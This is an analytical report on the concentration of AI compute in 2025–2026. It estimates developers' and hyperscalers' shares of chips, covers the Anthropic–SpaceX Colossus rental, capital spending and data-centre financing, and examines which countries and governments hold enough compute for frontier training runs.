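The estimate for Anthropic starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo written for investors by OpenAI, which as a rival has reasons to make Anthropic look small. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests even less compute. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google explain part of the difference, and Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity late in the year. SpaceXAI, the former xAI, is easier to estimate because most of its compute was in the two Colossus data centers near Memphis, for which SpaceX has published chip counts.

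### What the rest of the compute does

The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of running compute. If installation took two quarters instead of one, only 12 million H100e would have been running. DeepMind and Meta would then have had fewer working chips too, and the five developers' share would have been about 47 percent. Epoch AI's conclusion that they used less than half is probably right, but a long installation delay combined with a high figure for DeepMind would make it wrong.

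Only part of the other 9.9 million H100e can be assigned to particular users or uses. Meta's recommenders used about 0.8 million and Google's internal work outside DeepMind about 0.7 million. Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Chinese companies had officially bought about 1 million, and some of them also rent chips abroad. That leaves around 7 million H100e. Epoch suggests that the likely users of these are smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and groups working on images, audio, biology and robotics.

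Some of this compute could quickly be switched to frontier AI development. A cloud company can rent a chip to Anthropic once the current customer's contract ends, and Anthropic can offer that customer money to give it up sooner. Google and Meta, however, would have to take chips from the products that bring in most of their revenue.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic taking over?

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked through a simple case. Suppose two developers have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their compute grows by a third more than the total each year, so after t years their share is

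20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It reaches 40 percent after 2.4 years and about 84 percent after five. The growth has to slow eventually, because a developer that already uses most of the world's compute can't keep growing faster than the total.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18 percent of running compute at the end of 2025. On Epoch's assumptions, they should have about 24 percent at the end of 2026. We have no new estimates of their compute to test this directly, but we can check it roughly against their spending. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If their compute grew as fast as their spending in 2026 while the world's compute grew 2.6-fold, they would end the year with about 10 million of the world's 42 million H100e, or 24 percent.

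Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave a similar picture in a podcast interview earlier in 2026. He expected each company to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year, up from about 2 gigawatts or less, and said that the two would take about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026. Their share of the total would then be

(18 + 1.6 × 30) ÷ 2.6 ≈ 25 percent

Both figures fit Epoch's projection, although Patel's was a forecast. If the trend holds, the two companies' combined share will pass 40 percent in the second half of 2028. But their compute is growing faster than the world's mostly because of Anthropic. If Anthropic's growth slowed to OpenAI's threefold rate, the two companies would need almost five years to double their share.

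Anthropic's compute may also have grown more slowly than its spending, because the company paid high prices for chips it could use immediately. Its largest deal of this kind was with SpaceX.

### The rental of Colossus 1

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e. Anthropic needed the chips urgently because it had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter both grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had less need of the site because, according to Elon Musk, SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with mismatched chips and with delays in the connections to its other data centers.

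The deal didn't change any owner's share of the world's compute, but it changed how much each company could use. Applied to the December 2025 figures, it would have raised the compute available to Anthropic from 1.19 to 1.47 million H100e and cut that available to SpaceXAI, a direct rival, from 0.62 to 0.34 million. Anthropic would have had more than four times as much compute as SpaceXAI, up from about twice as much.

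Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at the two sites. That is a little over $3 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. Google, which owns more compute than anyone else, agreed to pay SpaceX a higher rate, about $4.50 per H100e-hour, for 110,000 chips from October 2026.

*'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded their agreements to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects to do in December. At the prices in the earlier Anthropic and Google deals, that would pay for 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic used in total a year earlier. If the two Colossus sites reach 2.1 million H100e by early 2027, as Epoch AI's forecast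 implies, SpaceXAI would be left with 0.5 to 0.9 million. That may be hardly more than it had at the end of 2025, even though SpaceX's fleet would have nearly quadrupled.

SpaceX can take the chips back fairly soon. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the first non-cancelable period ends in January 2027 and the second in March, after which either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore lose all this capacity by the end of May 2027, when it expects to be paying SpaceX at a rate of about $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments to other suppliers at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027.

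Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that the contract includes this condition. The condition will hardly matter from early 2027, when SpaceX will be able to give notice without a reason. Giving notice would lose SpaceX its largest customer, but it told American regulators that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers, which is believable while chips are scarce.

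### Choosing between owner and user shares

Contract length is the best guide to whether to use owner shares or user shares. User shares apply only while current contracts last, which is six years for OpenAI's chips at TensorWave but may be only a few months for Anthropic's at SpaceX. Owner shares are better for questions about what happens after those contracts end.

For Google and Meta, it also matters whether one counts the laboratory or the whole company. Excluding what it rented to others, Google as a whole used about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Meta used about 1.8 million. Using these figures instead of those for their laboratories raises the five users' combined share from 38 to 48 percent. The laboratory's figure shows how much compute the company currently gives to frontier AI, while the company's figure shows how much it could give if it were willing to sacrifice other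 products. Microsoft or Amazon might also belong among the five largest users, but there are no good estimates of the compute they use themselves, so nobody can calculate a reliable HHI by user.

The top five owners' share of compute rose from 63 to 71 percent during 2024 and 2025, then appears to have leveled off in 2026. Concentration among users started lower and has risen faster. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five developers used about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, or 29 percent of the roughly 5 million then running, compared with 38 percent a year later. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are mostly guesswork in both years, so the rise for OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence. Their combined share rose from about 12 percent at the end of 2024 to 18 percent at the end of 2025, and is probably now about 25 percent. A higher estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute, based on spending,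 would put their starting share at 14 percent, which still leaves a large increase.

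## Reading the hyperscalers' capital spending

Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips stop at the end of 2025, but the hyperscalers publish their capital spending every quarter and usually forecast it for the rest of the year. Capital spending, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

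### What each company has spent

All figures are in billions of dollars and, except for Oracle's, cover calendar years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Wording for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 131 | about 178 | 78.7 | about 220 | "meaningfully more" |
| Google | 53 | 90 | 132 | 51.4 | 195–205 | "increase significantly" |
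| Microsoft | 76 | 110 | about 120 | 45.2 | about 170 | no figure |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 86 | 34.9 | 135–145 | no figure |
| **Four companies** | **251** | **403** | **over 515** | **210** | **720–740** | |
| Oracle | 11 | 35 | | | | |

The four companies' 2024 figures and Amazon's 2025 figure come from their own results. Epoch AI estimated the other three companies' 2025 figures and both Oracle figures. Oracle's 2026 columns are empty because Fitzgerald's count doesn't include it.

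Fiscal years that differ from the calendar year can cause confusion. Microsoft's ends in June, so its *FY27 Q1* covers July to September 2026. Oracle's ends in May, and its 2025 figure covers the four quarters to November.

The nine-month figures for Microsoft and Amazon are calculated by subtraction. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion in 2026, including more than $50 billion in the last quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). That leaves about $120 billion for the first nine months. Amazon's figure is what remains of the four companies' nine-month total after subtracting the other three. Amazon's guidance would leave $42 billion for its last quarter, little more than half of what it spent in the third quarter.

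Amazon is unlikely to cut spending that deeply when it plans to spend more in 2027. The difference more likely arises because Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. On Fitzgerald's count, the four companies could therefore spend well over $740 billion in 2026.

Companies also count these leases differently. Microsoft includes them in its total, while Meta (2026) includes only the principal it repays on them. A July FactSet estimate, cited in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), put hyperscalers' 2026 spending near $800 billion by including finance leases and customers' prepayments. Because of such differences, two correct totals for "hyperscaler capex" can easily differ by $50 billion.

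No company has given a number for 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars.

### From dollars to chips

To get from capital spending to AI chips, one has to remove everything else the money buys. At Amazon that includes warehouses. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter, or 65 percent. (Fitzgerald's text says 73 percent, which doesn't match the dollar figures.)

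The next step is to separate computing equipment from buildings and power. Google said servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure. Microsoft similarly divides its spending into "short-lived" assets, mainly processors, and "long-lived" ones, such as data center sites. The short-lived share was about half in the quarter to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts it at about 66 percent in the next three quarters and 75 percent in the latest one.

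| Microsoft, quarter to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | $34.9 billion | $45.2 billion | +30% |
| Short-lived assets | $17.5 billion | $33.9 billion | +94% |
| Long-lived assets | $17.5 billion | $11.3 billion | −35% |

Microsoft spent almost twice as much on equipment as a year earlier. Its total capital spending understates this growth, because it rose by only 30 percent while Google's and Amazon's more than doubled. Part of the increase in equipment spending went on higher prices for memory and storage, so the computing capacity Microsoft bought probably grew less than its equipment spending.

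Short-lived assets still include ordinary servers, so the last step is to estimate how much went on AI chips. Microsoft is the easiest company to work through because it relies mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia purchases were about 30 percent of its capital spending in 2024:

- $76 billion × 0.30 ≈ $23 billion paid to Nvidia
- $23 billion × 0.84 ≈ $19 billion for computing products, if networking took the same share of Nvidia's sales as in 2025
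- $19 billion ÷ $28,000 per H100 ≈ 680,000 H100e

This estimate is probably too high, because Nvidia's computing revenue also includes sales of boards and complete systems. Multiplying all the Hopper chips sold that year by Microsoft's estimated share gives about 590,000, and Omdia counted 485,000. Converting dollars to chips is precise enough to distinguish half a million chips from a million, but not to rank two companies of similar size.

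The 30 percent itself rests on analysts' estimates of Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue, so running the calculation backward can't confirm them.

The share of Microsoft's capital spending that goes to Nvidia also changes over time. It was about 30 percent in 2024 and, by the same method, about 36 percent in 2025. Spending on short-lived assets is a better basis for estimating the latest quarter. If these assets made up half of Microsoft's 2024 spending, Nvidia received about 60 percent of that half. Applying 60 percent to the $33.9 billion of short-lived spending in the latest quarter gives about $20 billion, while applying the 2024 share of 30 percent to total spending gives less than $14 billion.

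Nvidia's results support the higher figure. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to hyperscale customers in roughly the same quarter. Microsoft would account for a third of those sales if it bought $20 billion, and less than a quarter if it bought $14 billion. Its share in 2025 was a little over a third, and no other evidence suggests it has fallen that far.

### Spending that the totals miss

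Leases are the largest gap in the capital spending figures. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that Microsoft's leases can last up to 20 years and that Oracle leases buildings to expand quickly. A lease that hasn't begun usually isn't counted in any company's capital spending. At the end of September 2026, Google had $152 billion of such leases and other obligations, and another $924 billion of purchase commitments. The purchase commitments equal more than four years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, although they also cover energy and inventory.

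Some of that inventory is TPU systems that Google will sell. Money spent on those chips isn't capital spending for Google, and the chips will belong to the buyers. Capital spending also leaves out rented capacity. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Google would supplement its own data centers with more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, which it would use but not own.

Leases can also cause double counting. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries", which implies that its capital spending includes some capacity from other companies. If a neocloud bought the chips, the same hardware may appear in both companies' figures.

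Joint ventures move spending to other companies' accounts. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its share of the investment is $8.2 billion, and outside investors provide the rest. Meta will lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029, so most of the cost will appear in its accounts as rent.

Spending by special purpose vehicles, companies that investors set up for one transaction, is harder still to find in the totals. In Broadcom's first financing deal for Anthropic, a vehicle called AI XPV Platform is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. These chips will not appear in any hyperscaler's capital spending, even though Google designed them.

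Broadcom supplies the chips and guarantees most of this debt. It pays only if Anthropic defaults, so the guarantee isn't capital spending either. The same is true of Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Spending totals show the purchases but not who would bear the loss.

### The price of one gigawatt

Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of AI data center can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's buildout, lets readers check his estimate against actual loans.

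The chips account for $34.5 billion of debt for slightly more than one gigawatt. Five data center projects that will house Anthropic's systems have raised another $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together, that is about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt. Building costs vary widely, with debt ranging from $7.7 billion per gigawatt at Abernathy to $13.3 billion at River Bend. The developers also put in their own money, so Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt is plausible.

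The table compares $45 billion with the budgets of possible buyers. For the state, it assumes an economy of $600 billion, roughly the size of Sweden's, and public spending of 40 percent of GDP.

| Buyer | Annual budget | Time needed to spend $45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest hyperscalers | about $730 billion of capital spending in 2026 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | $50 billion planned for compute in 2026 | 11 months |
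| Anthropic | nearly $40 billion for compute, at the latest quarter's rate | 14 months |
| CoreWeave | $5.1 billion of revenue in 2025 | 9 years |
| Mid-sized state | $240 billion of public spending | 10 weeks |

Measured this way, one gigawatt is a very large purchase for a state and more than a neocloud can afford without borrowing. For buyers that can borrow, the yearly payment matters more than the purchase price. CoreWeave, a neocloud, had 850 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025 because it borrowed against contracts with its customers.

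A buyer that financed a gigawatt on Anthropic's terms and repaid the chip debt over the five-year lease, at an average interest rate of about 6 percent, would pay $8.2 billion a year. Financing the buildings over ten years at 7.75 percent, the rate at one of the five projects, would add about $1.6 billion a year. The total would be almost $10 billion a year before electricity and staff.

Anthropic spent about that much on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The same amount would be 1.6 percent of the mid-sized state's GDP, a little less than the 2 percent that NATO long asked its members to spend on defense. The state could afford it but would have to replace the chips within a few years to stay near the frontier.

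### Does the cost keep others out?

The first argument for a barrier is that no neocloud or frontier developer has financial resources comparable to Google's. Google's free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Its operations brought in about $42 billion, enough to pay for 82 percent of its capital spending. But it had $242.5 billion in cash and securities a quarter earlier and had recently borrowed $100 billion, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*.

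Size also helps a buyer secure supply. A company that can commit to $924 billion of purchases can reserve chips, power and factory capacity years ahead. It also risks less if it orders too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will need. Google or Meta can use surplus chips for search or advertising, but a developer with only one kind of business has to pay for chips it can't use.

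This advantage is limited because the largest companies are running short of spare cash. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Meta plans to raise money by creating a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). If spending keeps rising in 2027, these companies will increasingly compete with everyone else for investors' money.

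Anthropic's buildout is the best evidence that newcomers can get that money. When the company announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed almost $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

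The terms of the chip loan show what lenders wanted in return. They divided it into three parts:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold. It then covers what A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. B lenders have no such protection and are paid last. Epoch AI points out that the 2.75-point difference between A2 and B is therefore the most the guarantee could be worth to an A2 lender.

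Broadcom's guarantee probably did more to increase the size of the loan than to lower its interest rate. If the whole loan had carried 8.5 percent, Anthropic's annual payments would have been about 7 percent higher, which a fast-growing developer could afford. But lenders put up only 13 percent of the money without the guarantee, and they probably would not have lent the other $30 billion at the same rate without it.

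The buildings also depended on outside support. Google agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack, which rents the five sites and supplies them to Anthropic, stops paying. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer at Lake Mariner in New York. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, helped a rival AI developer expand because Anthropic was going to fill the buildings with Google's TPUs.

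A company that wants to enter on a large scale therefore needs a supplier with good credit and a reason to help. Anthropic could offer Broadcom and Google enormous orders, and it was already a leading developer. A less established company has less to offer and would probably have to pay much more or borrow much less. This may be why The Information called capital the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from three neoclouds, while Epoch AI found that capital wasn't a bottleneck for Anthropic.

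The high cost is a barrier, but companies with fast-growing revenue or a supplier's guarantee can overcome it. It also affects who owns the chips more than who uses them. Anthropic gets the computing power, while an investor-financed vehicle owns the chips and suppliers gain a say in what happens if the arrangement runs into trouble.

### What the 2027 plans imply

If the four hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, their spending will grow by about 37 percent, down from about 80 percent in 2026. Epoch AI finds that AI chips provide about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so the 2027 spending would buy about 1.8 times as much new computing capacity as in 2026 (1.37 × 1.3).

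The effect on the top five's share of the world's compute depends on how fast everyone else's spending grows. The scenarios below start from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which 33 million arrived that year. They assume that the five companies own 70 percent of both the total and the 2026 arrivals, and that Oracle's spending changes at the same rate as the other four's.

| Change in spending in 2027 | Top five's share of additions | Top five's share of the stock at the end of 2027 |
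|---|---|---|
| Everyone +37% | 70% | 70% |
| Top five +37%, others double | 62% | 65% |
| Top five +37%, others flat | 76% | 73% |
| Top five flat, others halve | 82% | 75% |

The top five's share looks most likely to be between 65 and 70 percent if lenders stay willing to lend. Broadcom's plans for Anthropic and OpenAI include 6.3 gigawatts of new computing that starts arriving in 2027. At the price in Anthropic's loan, that would mean more than $200 billion of chips, though some will arrive after 2027 and Google may own part of what Anthropic uses. If investors' vehicles buy most of the chips, as in the first deal, the top five's share should fall.

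The last row of the table approximates conditions in a credit crisis. Google could have maintained more than four-fifths of its third-quarter spending without borrowing. A neocloud that borrows to buy chips would have to stop ordering almost at once. The top five would therefore end up with a larger share of AI compute, even though they would buy less than planned.

A fall in demand for AI would hurt the hyperscalers more directly. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, but those contracts would be worth less if the customers couldn't pay. Concentration could still rise, because defaults would put chips on the market when few companies had the money to buy them. If Google took over Anthropic's first gigawatt of financed TPUs, the top five's share would rise by almost three percentage points.

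Oracle is probably the most exposed of the five, because it bought chips for OpenAI and owes rent on the buildings that house them. If another hyperscaler had bought all of Oracle's chips at the end of 2025, CoreWeave would have become the fifth-largest owner, and the top-five share would have risen from 71 to about 75 percent.

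## Deciding which states have frontier compute

Company totals do not show which countries the chips are in, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon run data centers around the world. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. How many of those countries have frontier compute depends on how much compute is required and whether foreign-owned chips on a state's territory count as its own.

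### Following chips through customs

Both shares come from AI Chip Imports, a dataset that Epoch AI released in October 2026. It relies on customs records, which work unusually well for AI chips because nearly all advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan. Customs officials record the chips when they are shipped to foreign buyers, whoever designed them. The records can also include chips bound for unannounced data centers, which a register of data centers would miss.

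But chips often cross more than one border. A chip may go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to a data center in Texas. Estimating how much compute a country keeps therefore means subtracting its exports from its imports. If a country imports $10 billion of AI servers and exports $7 billion, it keeps $3 billion worth. If servers cost $30,000 per H100e, that is 100,000 H100e. Chips that China makes for its own use never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds domestic production separately.

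The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the dataset, reports that the United States accounted for 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Under the projection that gave 42 million H100e for the end of September, designers had sold about 33 million by the end of June, including 13 million in 2026. If the overall American share is 72 percent, the United States must have had about 68 percent of the 20 million sold before 2026.

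China received 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere: (10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.5. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to the export rules.

Customs data are weakest at distinguishing AI chips from other goods. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* points out that the product codes cover all processors, memory and computers. Counting only goods labelled as chips would also miss most of the chips a country receives. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import around 15 percent of the world's chip production to meet its needs. Yet the country reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, when world exports were around $800 billion. Many of the missing chips presumably arrived inside phones, servers and other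 finished products. The same trade data treat Hong Kong as separate from China, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong is counted as an export twice.

Two countries can also record the same trade differently. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. At $30,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would be roughly 100,000 H100e. Moving that many chips from one country to another changes world shares by half a percentage point at most. But that many chips is several times what a large training run needs, so customs data can give a reliable estimate of the American share and still leave doubt about whether Malaysia passes a threshold for frontier compute.

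### Why an earlier estimate gave China 15 percent

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which counts known sites instead of shipments, put the United States at about 75 percent and China at 15 percent in March 2025. The two methods give similar figures for the United States. Most of their difference on China comes from the unit, because the study's shares measure 16-bit arithmetic. The study also gives totals in H100e: 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. If all other countries together had another 50,000, the American share was about 80 percent and China's about 10 percent. China's share is probably lower in H100e because more of its listed systems used older chips without fast 8-bit arithmetic.

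The agreement at 10 percent is partly luck. The list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Chinese owners publish little. For that reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters, which come from similar site data, as lower bounds. The list also shows China's share rising to about 40 percent at the start of 2022 and then falling, but its compilers could not tell whether the rise was real.

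Richardson and colleagues cite a lower figure for the American share, Synergy Research Group's estimate of 54 percent, but it covers computing capacity in general. The United States has a larger share of AI chips than of ordinary data centers.

The European Union ranks third in the site data, after the United States and China, with about 5 percent of the H100e. This probably overstates Europe's share, because many of its large machines are public and easy to find. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. That campus had 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or about 480,000 H100e. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI site known to be operating.

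Eighteen percent of 33 million is 5.9 million H100e, many times what Europe's reported sites hold. The rest must be in Asia and the Gulf, or in data centers too small or too private to appear on a public list. Large sites are rare outside the United States. China has three of the 60 largest, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

### Chips on a state's soil and chips its companies own

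The country where an industry operates may not be the country that owns it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one of the nine activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies are linked to one. Neither the location of an activity nor the nationality of the companies linked to it proves that a government controls it.

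The most detailed work on this difference for compute is *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025). They examine how much AI compute a country has on its territory, and which countries the owners of its data centers and the designers of its chips come from. Their data cover nine public cloud companies, which have about 70 percent of the world market. These companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centers, and 132 of the regions had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training.

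An earlier census by the same group named these categories of countries. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes them as the "Compute North", which can develop AI, the "Compute South", which can mainly run finished models, and the "Compute Desert", which has no meaningful AI compute. By the newer count, 24 countries are in the Compute North, 9 are in the Compute South, and the rest are in the Compute Desert.

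The census shows where a customer can rent suitable chips but not how many there are, so a region with a few hundred H100s counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out government machines and sites such as Colossus, whose owner doesn't run a public cloud. It is therefore better evidence that most states have almost no frontier compute than that 24 states have enough of it.

American companies own much of the compute that other states host. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI had 78 percent of the world's compute, while about 68 percent was in the United States. The 10-point difference implies that American companies had at least 2 million H100e abroad, or around 45 percent of all the compute outside the United States and China. Both shares could be off by several points, so the true figure might be well below or above 45 percent, but this estimate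 is close to the 48 percent that Richardson and colleagues estimated from investment value.

In their data, the host countries' own companies and agencies operated projects worth only 11 percent of the total, or 19 percent among projects described as being for AI. Of the investment with a known American or Chinese operator, all was American-operated in 26 countries and all was Chinese-operated in eight others, mostly in Africa and South Asia.

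Some governments have begun to include ownership in their rules. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as workloads become more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. A Microsoft data center in Frankfurt counts as German compute by location but might not qualify for the most sensitive work. If the chip designer's nationality also counted, almost no state outside the United States and China would qualify.

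### How many chips a frontier model needs

A common yardstick is a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply to a model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. In training it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so 40 percent of that rate is a realistic assumption. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds.

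H100s needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

A run ten times as large needs 320,000 H100s. Both numbers are for 90 days of training. A developer willing to train for 180 days needs half as many chips, and using 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training lowers the number further.

The cost of the smaller run would not stop many states. About 12,700 Blackwell chips provide 32,000 H100e and need 27 megawatts. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the price in Anthropic's recent financing, the chips and buildings would cost $1.2 billion. A state with an annual budget of $240 billion spends that much in about two days. The larger cluster would need about 270 megawatts and cost $12 billion.

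Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centers in different countries and found that speed matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million, or over 5 percent of its value. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual American price for power if it can open a year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest because they build fastest, and Germany ranked last because its projects take longest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

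A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass every year. In 2022, 32,000 H100e would have been more than a tenth of all the compute Nvidia and Google sold. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped that much TPU capacity every day and a half. Many states can therefore get the hardware for one such training run, though a leading developer's algorithms and data are harder to get.

### What governments themselves own

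Governments used to own the largest AI machines. In 2019 the largest was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 percent. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and the leading public ones 1.9-fold.

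Even 15 percent greatly overstates the public share of all AI compute, because the list covers public machines far better than private ones. The listed systems total about 1.06 million H100e, and the public 15 percent is roughly 160,000. Chip designers had sold about 9 million H100e by March 2025. Governments and universities therefore had less than 2 percent of the world's compute if the list included every public machine, or less than 4 percent if it missed half of them.

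The table lists four well-known public machines that were running at the end of 2025. Their chips are all about as fast as an H100, so no conversion is needed. The last column assumes that each machine does nothing else and reaches 40 percent of its peak speed.

| Machine | Government | AI chips | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 44,544 | 65 days |
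| JUPITER | Germany and the EU's EuroHPC program | about 24,000 | 4 months |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,128 | 16 months |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 | 17 months |

Only El Capitan passes the 90-day test, and the United States built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. JUPITER comes close, but hundreds of research groups share it. Giving it to one AI project for four months would mean turning most of them away.

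Larger public projects usually involve companies. The EU plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips match Nvidia's Blackwell, each site would have 250,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^27 operations in less than four months. The plan relies on companies for much of the money, so the sites would not be government-owned in the way JUPITER is. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system of similar size that it is working on with Nvidia and Oracle. India's government offers researchers and start-ups subsidized access to about 38,000 chips, but private data center companies own the chips.

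The Gulf states are the hardest to classify. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, so the state can appoint its managers and decide what it buys. Its first announced order was for 18,000 Blackwells, or about 45,000 H100e, enough to pass the 10^26 test. If state-owned companies count, Saudi Arabia passes once those chips are running. China would also pass, since its state-owned telecom companies run large AI clusters. A stricter rule that counts only ministries, laboratories and public universities would exclude both countries. The wider rule is better for judging what a state could do in an emergency, and the stricter one is better for judging what its officials can use immediately, without negotiating.

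Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales are a poor measure of how much compute governments own. They made up about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025, or around $30 billion. If buyers spent the usual share on computing products and paid $16,600 per H100e, they received about 1.5 million H100e. The public supercomputers JUPITER, ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI together have about 36,000, or 2 percent of that. Including other public machines would raise the share, but not close to half, so companies must own most of what Nvidia sells under this name.

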